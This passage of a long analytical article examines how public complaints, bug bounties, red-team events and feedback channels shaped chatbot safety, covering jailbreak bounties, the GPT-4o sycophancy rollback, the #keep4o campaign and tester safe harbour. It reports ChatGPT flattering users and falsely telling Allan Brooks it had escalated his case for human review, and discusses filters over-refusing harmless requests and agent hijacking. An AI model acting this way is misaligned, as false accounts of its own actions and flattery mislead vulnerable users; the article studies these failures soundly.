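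One task was close to the complaints about needless refusals. Participants had to show that a model overcorrected by treating similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently, for instance by answering one and refusing the other. This task drew 191 conversations, the fewest of the 21 tasks, compared with 2,350 for getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. People at a hackers' conference are probably more interested in breaking into systems than in documenting excessive caution, so the event may have been a poor way to find the fault that ChatGPT's users complained about most persistently.

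### What companies did with the results

The full report appeared in April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. It was written by people from Humane Intelligence, AI Village, Google and Cohere, which had also supplied a model. According to the summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the company behind each reply. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied models with extra filters.

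Leaving out the names may have made companies more willing to take part. But it also meant readers could not tell whose chatbot had failed or check whether the company later fixed it. The summary suggests companies could use the conversations as a benchmark, for example to measure refusals, but gives no example of a company that had done so. Singh and colleagues mention one later use, a bias bounty that Humane Intelligence itself created from the data in 2024.

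The exercise may have had more influence on the government. White House officials said in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that it had helped create norms for continuous testing by outsiders. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reported that Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, was working on an executive order based on the results. That October, President Biden signed an order requiring companies building the most advanced models to test them in this way and report the results to the government.

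But the order came more than five months before the full report, so the detailed findings can't have influenced it much. The White House had obtained voluntary commitments on AI from leading companies in July, before the event, and would probably have introduced such a requirement anyway. The 2,500 people who queued to test chatbots on the first day may have helped to show that public testing was practical.

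Other organisers have since run similar events. *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (Singapore AISI, 2025) describes a Singapore government event in late 2024 in which over 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. A contest in Las Vegas would have covered these stereotypes and languages badly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. Several leading AI companies joined American and British government institutes in studying the data.

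### Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' replies. Anthropic came closest, with an invitation-only programme that paid for safety problems in its released models. That month it announced a new programme, described in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, that would pay up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

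This definition deals with much of OpenAI's 2023 objection. The fixed questions make it fairly clear whether someone has succeeded, and a method that works on all of them is unlikely to be a fluke. The definition also excludes the many small jailbreaks that overwhelmed the judges of the OLMo trial, which took place at almost the same time. Participants tested the safeguards before Anthropic released them, so the company could still change them.

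Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of filters trained to recognise dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a model protected by these filters to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

However, the filters also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The bounty could not have revealed the excess refusals because it paid only for harmful answers, and all 183 participants would have failed against a chatbot that refused everything. Anthropic measured refusals separately and rebuilt the filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

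From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break the new version. It set eight questions about chemical weapons and added prize money on the third day. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The number who passed the first question was also 339, so Anthropic may have left out people who passed none.

The filters held for five days before four entrants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including prizes for two of them that it had not promised, and published the winners' names.

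The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it said that in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. The challenge was harder in that most participants had only a week, while someone determined to build a weapon could take much longer.

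Participants in the open challenge found a weakness that the invited researchers had not found in the earlier version. This is some evidence for letting anyone take part, though the two groups attacked different filters and faced different questions. Anthropic said it would use the findings in future versions. It later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

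The participants therefore probably influenced how well Anthropic enforced its rule, but they had no say in what the rule was. Few would have wanted a say, since hardly anyone argues that a chatbot should explain how to make chemical weapons. Anthropic would have found it much harder to write a bounty for disputed subjects such as erotica or political persuasion, where people disagree about which answers are failures.

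### OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI adopted a similar approach for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to use one universal jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and considered applications from others. Testing began on 16 September 2025.

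In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 on 27 July. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. The higher reward might mean that the safeguards had become harder to beat, or that OpenAI wanted more people to try.

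On 25 March 2026 OpenAI also launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which is open to the public and covers more kinds of harm. It is for problems that could cause real harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The most important are flaws in agents, such as one that lets a piece of text take control of someone's agent and make it leak their private information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, for reports that describe a serious, consistently reproducible problem and suggest how to fix it.

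OpenAI rewards reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This makes reports much easier to check. Ten attempts have about a one in a thousand chance of missing an attack that works half the time, but about a 90% chance of missing one that works 1% of the time. The rule also excludes attacks that rarely work but could still do a lot of damage. An attack with a 1% success rate, used on 100,000 people, would succeed about 1,000 times.

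OpenAI still does not pay for general jailbreaks. Its examples are jailbreaks that make the model use rude language or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI thus now uses its 2023 argument to judge individual reports, which makes more sense than using it to exclude almost all of them.

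User reports of flattery, political bias or needless refusals probably fall outside all of OpenAI's bounties. These problems affect far more conversations than universal jailbreaks do, but each case does little harm and seldom has a discrete fix.

### Google, Microsoft and who can take part

Google (2023) extended its existing bounty to AI in October 2023 and described this as part of fulfilling the commitments companies had made at the White House. Anthropic also linked its 2024 bounty to those commitments. Government pressure therefore explains these programmes at least as well as user pressure does. The exclusions in Google's original rules included harmful answers that were already available online.

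In October 2025 Google replaced this arrangement with a separate AI programme. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and what it calls alignment issues, though an injection that altered someone's account would presumably still qualify.

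Google wants people to report bad replies through the buttons in its products, since a useful report has to include details such as the model and the context. This is a better argument than OpenAI's original one, because staff need those details to work out what went wrong. But Google doesn't pay for reports made this way, and in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, few of the ChatGPT users who had written comments through similar features got a response.

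Google also said that it used researchers' feedback to design the new programme, which has a single table of rewards for abuse and security problems. Google publicly credited this change to outsiders, but it concerns how Google pays them, and the chatbot's users would not notice it.

Microsoft also has an AI bounty, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws. The table gives the latest terms announced for the other companies' main programmes.

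| Programme | Who can take part | Largest reward | Jailbreaks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Public | $20,000 at launch in 2023 | Only with a security effect | OpenAI, TechTarget |
| OpenAI safety | Public | $7,500 | General ones excluded | OpenAI, SecurityWeek |
| OpenAI biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Universal ones only | OpenAI |
| Anthropic model safety | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Universal ones | Anthropic, *FLARE-AI* |
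| Google AI | Public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Excluded | SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine |

The programmes that pay most for jailbreaks choose their participants. Companies understandably would not want to give just anyone a reason to practise extracting information about biological weapons, but this selection means that a member of r/ChatGPTJailbreak with no professional record might have struggled to get in, however good their prompts were.

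### What participants must keep secret

OpenAI's 2023 bounty forbade people to publish the vulnerabilities they submitted, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure would have let them publish eventually. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that the ban was shortsighted. She said that the best researchers refuse to sign up to such terms when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix.

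OpenAI's biology programmes have even stricter confidentiality rules. The GPT-5 agreement covered every prompt, reply, finding and message, and people accepted into the 2026 programme must also sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is easier to justify for these programmes because a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But OpenAI could publish how many people took part and how many succeeded without revealing a method, as Anthropic did after its public challenge.

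Singh and colleagues warn that companies forced to disclose their tests might run fewer of them or make them easier to pass. They also point out that, unless a company has offered safe harbour, people who test its model without permission can lose their accounts or face lawsuits in the United States, even if they act in good faith.

Even paid testers often don't learn what happened to their findings. One told Singh and colleagues that the developers had talked about using his team's prompts to update the safety filters. Changes to the content policy, which tells users what they can't do, also seemed to be "on the table". He never found out whether either had changed.

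## GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026: misleading ratings and a contested withdrawal

OpenAI's bounties probably do not cover flattery, and the company's own tests also failed to stop an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users complained publicly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, other users protested so strongly that the company brought it back and kept it available until February 2026.

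### How ratings can reward flattery

For the April update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in fine-tuning. This seemed reasonable because, as OpenAI later noted, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people also give it to replies that merely please them.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a weak business plan. An honest reply that points out the flaws disappoints some users, who press thumbs down, while most users press thumbs up on a flattering reply that calls the plan bold. They rate the reply within seconds, long before the business fails, and as Cooper and Zafiroglu noted, they can't revise the rating later.

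Nobody rates the replies a model writes during training, so a company usually trains a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them. The company then combines this prediction with its other scores. In a hypothetical example, an honest reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted user rating, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight given to quality | Weight given to ratings | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
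|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher once ratings count for more than a third of the total. Praise also suits almost any request, so a model can easily learn it as a general habit.

OpenAI believes that something similar happened to GPT-4o. It has not published its weights, but it said the changes in the update had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Besides the ratings, changes to how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

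### Good figures and uneasy testers

Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's prepared tests. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and some OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI's usual trial with a small share of users also went well. But a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well in a trial that counted them, so adding more users would not have exposed the fault.

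Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But a New York Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had considered the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to the investigation, managers went ahead because users in the trial had returned more often. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable user data more weight than the doubts of its staff.

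Other users had given OpenAI an earlier hint. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. These people were not complaining, so a form for reporting problems would have missed them, and they would probably have given their conversations a thumbs-up.

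### The public posts and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT's excessive enthusiasm on social media, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. Willison's favourite came from a Reddit user whose business idea, literal "shit on a stick", ChatGPT had praised. Among the more worrying examples, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

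By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it started the rollback on Monday. It said it had watched early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback. The public posts probably mattered most, because ratings and usage had favoured the update only days earlier and were unlikely to reverse over a weekend. Journalists were also interested, but mostly followed what users had posted. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". This is one of the clearest cases of users changing a chatbot's behaviour, though staff who already had doubts may have needed little persuading.

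In that first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and gave few details. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called the flattery manipulation and demanded to know how the model changed from day to day. OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May and disclosed the new score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it had expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI did not mention the forum, but it had clearly noticed that people wanted a better explanation.

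OpenAI also changed its release checks. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if trial figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations even when an update was small. It said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, but did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

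The users who posted screenshots showed OpenAI that its checks had failed, but they had not asked for these procedures. OpenAI's staff worked out what to change. The procedures could matter more than the rollback because they affect later models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has since used them to block a launch.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

The earlier version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Old conversations then opened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

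A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But it presented the switch mainly as a move to a better model and a way to spare users from choosing among models with confusing names, rather than as a safety measure.

Many users had liked being able to choose between models. One told OpenAI's staff on Reddit that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", not coding. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber who had used different models for ideas, logic, research and writing, and cancelled when the models disappeared overnight. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people in relationships with chatbots, one user wrote that GPT-4o had been "my partner, my safe place, my soul".

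Some complaints were about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a writer who said GPT-5 had pretended to have read their story when it clearly hadn't. Part of the trouble was temporary, because the program that chose between GPT-5's several models was broken for much of the first day. Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Willison (2025).

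On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. By 12 August every paying customer had it in the menu by default, according to VentureBeat, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Users on the free plan did not get it back.

The evidence that users caused this reversal is about as strong as such evidence gets. Altman credited them specifically, he acted within about a day, and paying users got what they asked for. No regulator or court had demanded GPT-4o's return. OpenAI could also grant the request easily because it was still running the model for developers.

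Altman apologized for how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o but did not commit the company to keeping it. In a long post on X, he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* recounts that he told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up" in the launch, but that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o, he said he had not felt an ounce.

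### Who campaigned and why

Users organised the protest under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it as a tool. These groups overlapped, and most posts fitted none of the study's categories. One user who had named their companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

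Lai also compared how often users demanded rights, such as a say in which model they used. They did so in 52% of posts that described the change as coercion, with words such as "forced" or "imposed", and in about 15% of posts that did not clearly complain of losing a choice. Only 31 posts described the change as coercion, so the 52% represents 16 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. All the posts in the study came from 381 accounts.

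*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a much longer period, using 61,846 original posts collected from X between August 2025 and March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

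Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. The preliminary checks on its accuracy cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, and involve one human reader. The broad pattern is probably sound, but small differences between categories may not be.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that newer models were less capable. Lai's and Wu's findings only partly support this. Attachment was the most common reason in both studies, but many people also complained about lost work, poor replies or having no choice. A novelist can reasonably prefer the model that gives better notes on a draft, regardless of how it scores on other tasks.

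### The switch in September

After GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who selected it did not always get answers from it. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In late September users noticed ChatGPT switching models partway through conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that this could happen when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

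The campaigners called the switching secret, which is partly unfair because OpenAI had announced the general plan weeks earlier, but people mid-conversation could easily have missed it. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman admitted in October that the restrictions had been too tight and said later that month that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o.

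This dispute concerned safety policy more directly than the one in August. OpenAI wanted a more cautious model to answer people in distress, while the campaigners argued that such people had the greatest need for the model they knew. In Wu's study, a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour.

### The campaigners' case

In their press release, the campaigners describe GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people deal with a world not designed for them. They deny that it isolated people and say that many users' human relationships improved. They also accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy, saying it encouraged people to bond with the model and then treated the bond as an illness. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 with an emotionally expressive demonstration, and Altman tweeted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love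 with an AI.

They had some reason to feel insulted. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, according to Wu.

The campaign's main evidence is the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), which analysed 645 responses. Of the 362 GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition who answered the question, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Most had looked for a replacement, and 95% of those said they had found nothing adequate. Of 421 people still using GPT-4o, 47% said they had lost support at a critical moment because they feared being switched to another model.

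Duchesne and Xu disclosed that they are campaign members. They recruited participants through #keep4o and a subreddit for complaints about ChatGPT, so people whom GPT-4o had harmed or bored were unlikely to take part. The survey is good evidence that some disabled people found the model very useful, but it can't show how many did, or how they compare with those it harmed.

The comparison with antidepressants, which the press release repeats, is much weaker. It rests on the finding that people who relied more on GPT-4o also remembered their lives improving more. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, but the survey had no comparison group. The press release also exaggerates Lai's study, claiming that it proved the protest was "mathematically predictable" and established a neurological form of bereavement. Lai studied posts on X, with no brain data,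 and warned against reading the results as cause and effect.

### Why OpenAI refused the second time

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounded. With these improvements in place, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

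The campaigners objected that most of the people in that calculation were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. Including them did make the share look smaller. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying ones. Subscribers also had to pick the model from a submenu for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek news site To Vima. The report estimated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Even so, most paying customers had evidently switched to other models.

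The announcement did not mention danger as a reason. According to the same report, officials inside the company said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted people to use safer models. That February, Keegan reported in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* that OpenAI also faced thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, which a California judge had combined into one case. Altman said publicly that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and had become something to worry about more, according to Fortune (2026).

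OpenAI had promised plenty of notice but gave only fifteen days. The campaigners demanded continued access, an apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to run it elsewhere. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February. OpenAI retired the model that day as planned, though business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

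Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August. The August protest had succeeded and this one failed, so the number of posts can't explain the difference. By February, OpenAI had given some notice and improved the replacement, most customers had left GPT-4o, and the lawsuits had made keeping it riskier. The campaign won six more months of access, and OpenAI credited it fairly specifically with influencing the later models. But the campaigners found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o, so the improvements did not give them what they had wanted.

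### Two protests about the same warmth

In April 2025, users' ratings favoured the flattering update, but users who posted in public objected to it. In August, users who posted in public favoured the warmer model. Warmth is different from flattery, and the campaigners were not defending the update that OpenAI had withdrawn. Still, many people evidently enjoy a chatbot that is on their side. OpenAI had warned in 2023 about sycophantic AIs that amplify people's beliefs. By 2025, some of its customers would pay for a model that critics described in similar terms.

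The April complaints were easier to check than the August posts. Anyone could read ChatGPT's praise for a terrible idea and see that the praise was undeserved. The August posts mostly described how GPT-4o had made people feel or what it had helped them do, which strangers could not verify from a screenshot.

Critics can also treat these accounts as symptoms of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. This is a serious possibility, and the delighted emails of March 2025 show that people in trouble may not know it. But the campaigners were right to object to treating every defence of GPT-4o as evidence of dependence, because then no user could ever show that the model had helped them.

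Settling the matter would require a representative sample of GPT-4o's users and a measure of how they were doing that didn't rely on their opinion of the model. Neither the lawsuits, which involved people who had suffered, nor the campaign's survey, which drew people who were grateful, provided such a sample. OpenAI could have drawn a better one.

A better-planned withdrawal would have helped under either interpretation. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Replika had already let existing users return to an earlier version. For someone who is dependent, a gradual change is probably safer than losing the model overnight, though keeping it available indefinitely could prolong the dependence.

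The campaign was still active in October 2026, when users filled Altman's Reddit question session with requests for GPT-4o, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A supporter called BlueBeba had just proposed that OpenAI release the weights of retired models but keep its data and training methods private. The proposal is now more urgent for the campaigners because GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

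Releasing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model and let people who depend on it keep a version that no company could alter. The release would also be permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw a harmful update from everyone in about a day because it held the only copy.

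## What each channel finds, misses and gets fixed

People campaigned for GPT-4o mostly on X and Reddit, although they could also have used ChatGPT's feedback buttons or written to OpenAI's support staff. Going public made sense because OpenAI can ignore a thumbs-down without anyone noticing, but not thousands of posts. For some other failures, public protest is useless or even dangerous, and another channel works better.

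| | Public communities | Bug bounties | Organised testing | Structured feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, but mostly heavy or angry users | Anyone for most flaws, but usually chosen applicants for jailbreaks | Invited experts, or people who attend an event | Any user, or a sample recruited for a survey |
| Failures covered | Anything people notice and can show or describe | Flaws within the published scope, mostly security | Whatever the organisers ask people to test | Mostly faults in a single reply |
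| Speed | Hours or days once many people post | Depends on how quickly staff can reproduce the flaw | Before launch for invited testers, months for some public events | Instant to send, but slow to affect training |
| Secrecy | Little, except on some Discord servers | Usually until the company agrees to publication | High for invited testers, lower for public events | Private |
| Reward | Attention | Cash, such as up to $50,000 in OpenAI's biology programme | Pay, prizes or early access | Usually none |
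| Legal protection | Little, and jailbreakers can lose their accounts | Often safe harbour within the scope | The company's permission | Seldom needed |
| Reply to the reporter | Rare, though managers sometimes answer in public | A decision on whether to pay | Testers often never learn the outcome | Rare |
| Best evidence of policy change | OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 | Anthropic said it would use the winning jailbreaks to improve its filters | OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse more requests about dangerous chemicals | OpenAI revised its rule on political content after a survey |

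Public communities look better in the last row partly because outsiders can see the evidence. Anyone can compare a protest on Reddit with the announcement that followed it. Bounties and invited testing may have changed more than outsiders know, since participants often can't discuss what they found.

Bounties are the most dependable way to get an answer, because the company has to decide whether to pay. OpenAI also offers to credit people who report security flaws when it publishes an advisory.

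### Which channel could have found three known failures

The more people use a chatbot, the more likely someone is to encounter a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. Fifty testers who each hold 20 conversations together have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million users who each hold one will see it about 100 times. But if the fault appears in half of all two-hour conversations, one patient tester will probably find it within a few evenings.

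Bing's hostility in long conversations, which led Microsoft to limit their length in February 2023, was much closer to the second case. Organised testing could have found it if Microsoft had told a few testers to keep talking. Ratings could also have helped if staff had compared those given early in conversations with those given late. A bounty for security flaws would not have covered hostile replies.

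Users found the fault, but Microsoft apparently overlooked the early complaint on its own forum and acted only after many people had posted the chatbot's hostile replies. The public was much better at making Microsoft pay attention, though it had no special ability to discover this fault.

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was even easier to find because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Users' ratings favored the update, and although some of OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release, the company withdrew the update only after public complaints.

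A bounty program that paid for reports of Model Spec violations could also have covered flattery, but the public found the problem in a weekend, and the program would have had to work extremely fast to find it sooner.

Finding a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with a biological weapon takes skill, so ordinary users are unlikely to come across one by accident. Ratings wouldn't help, because someone who wanted such an answer would hardly report the chatbot for giving it. Jailbreaking communities might well find one, but publishing it there could help a murderer.

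Bounties and organised testing suit this failure best. The closest published success is Anthropic's open challenge of February 2025, in which one entrant found a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, government researchers have also found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether any of these findings involved biology.

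Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty must already have a ChatGPT account, so a talented jailbreaker whose account the company has closed might not be eligible.

### Allan Brooks's report

Flattery can do its worst damage over weeks, in conversations that nobody else sees. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user called Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. This went on for nearly a month. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the conversations with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that they ran to over a million words.

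Once Brooks realised what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT for other people. He told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would review it.

When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

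ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review or detect whether an automatic system has flagged one. Brooks was sceptical enough to try another route, but someone who believed the replies would have had no reason to. Another distressed user, who died that April, had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

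Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described a severe psychological impact, said he feared for other users, and offered complete transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

Brooks wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm, and asked support to pass it to the company's safety or legal staff. Support replied a second time with a general explanation of why chatbots state false things, and advised him to give a thumbs-down to any chatbot response that was incorrect or otherwise problematic. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but again nobody addressed the details.

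A thumbs-down rates a single reply, so it would have been almost useless to Brooks. He was complaining about weeks of replies that had built on one another, and no single message would have shown OpenAI how the replies had drawn him in.

Adler sympathises with the support team, which receives an enormous number of questions and includes many people who are not equipped to deal with users in crisis. But OpenAI already had better ways to recognise this case. Its own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when Adler analysed the transcripts, so the company could probably have noticed the conversation without hearing from Brooks.

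Brooks's case helps explain why people take complaints to the press or social media even when they would rather report them privately, though one case isn't enough to tell how often support mishandles such reports. The public learned of his experience through a New York Times profile by Kashmir Hill, who put him in touch with Adler.

### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Brooks took no legal risk by writing to OpenAI, because he had not been trying to break its rules. People who deliberately provoke failures can lose their accounts or, in principle, be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and proposed that companies make two promises to people who test in good faith.

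The first is a legal safe harbour, which would protect testers from lawsuits if they respected other people's privacy, reported flaws promptly and usually kept dangerous details confidential for about 90 days. Some companies already promised this for security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether someone had acted in good faith, which made the promise much less reassuring.

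The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect testers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. Universities or non-profit groups could approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or companies could offer a transparent appeal to testers whose accounts they had suspended.

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material.

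They also report that uncertainty led some researchers to study milder problems or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had done safety research anyway, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start and may understate the problem. But the authors' own bad experiences may have made them more likely to notice it.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused an answer or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide quickly whether to stop them, before it can know what they will do with the answer.

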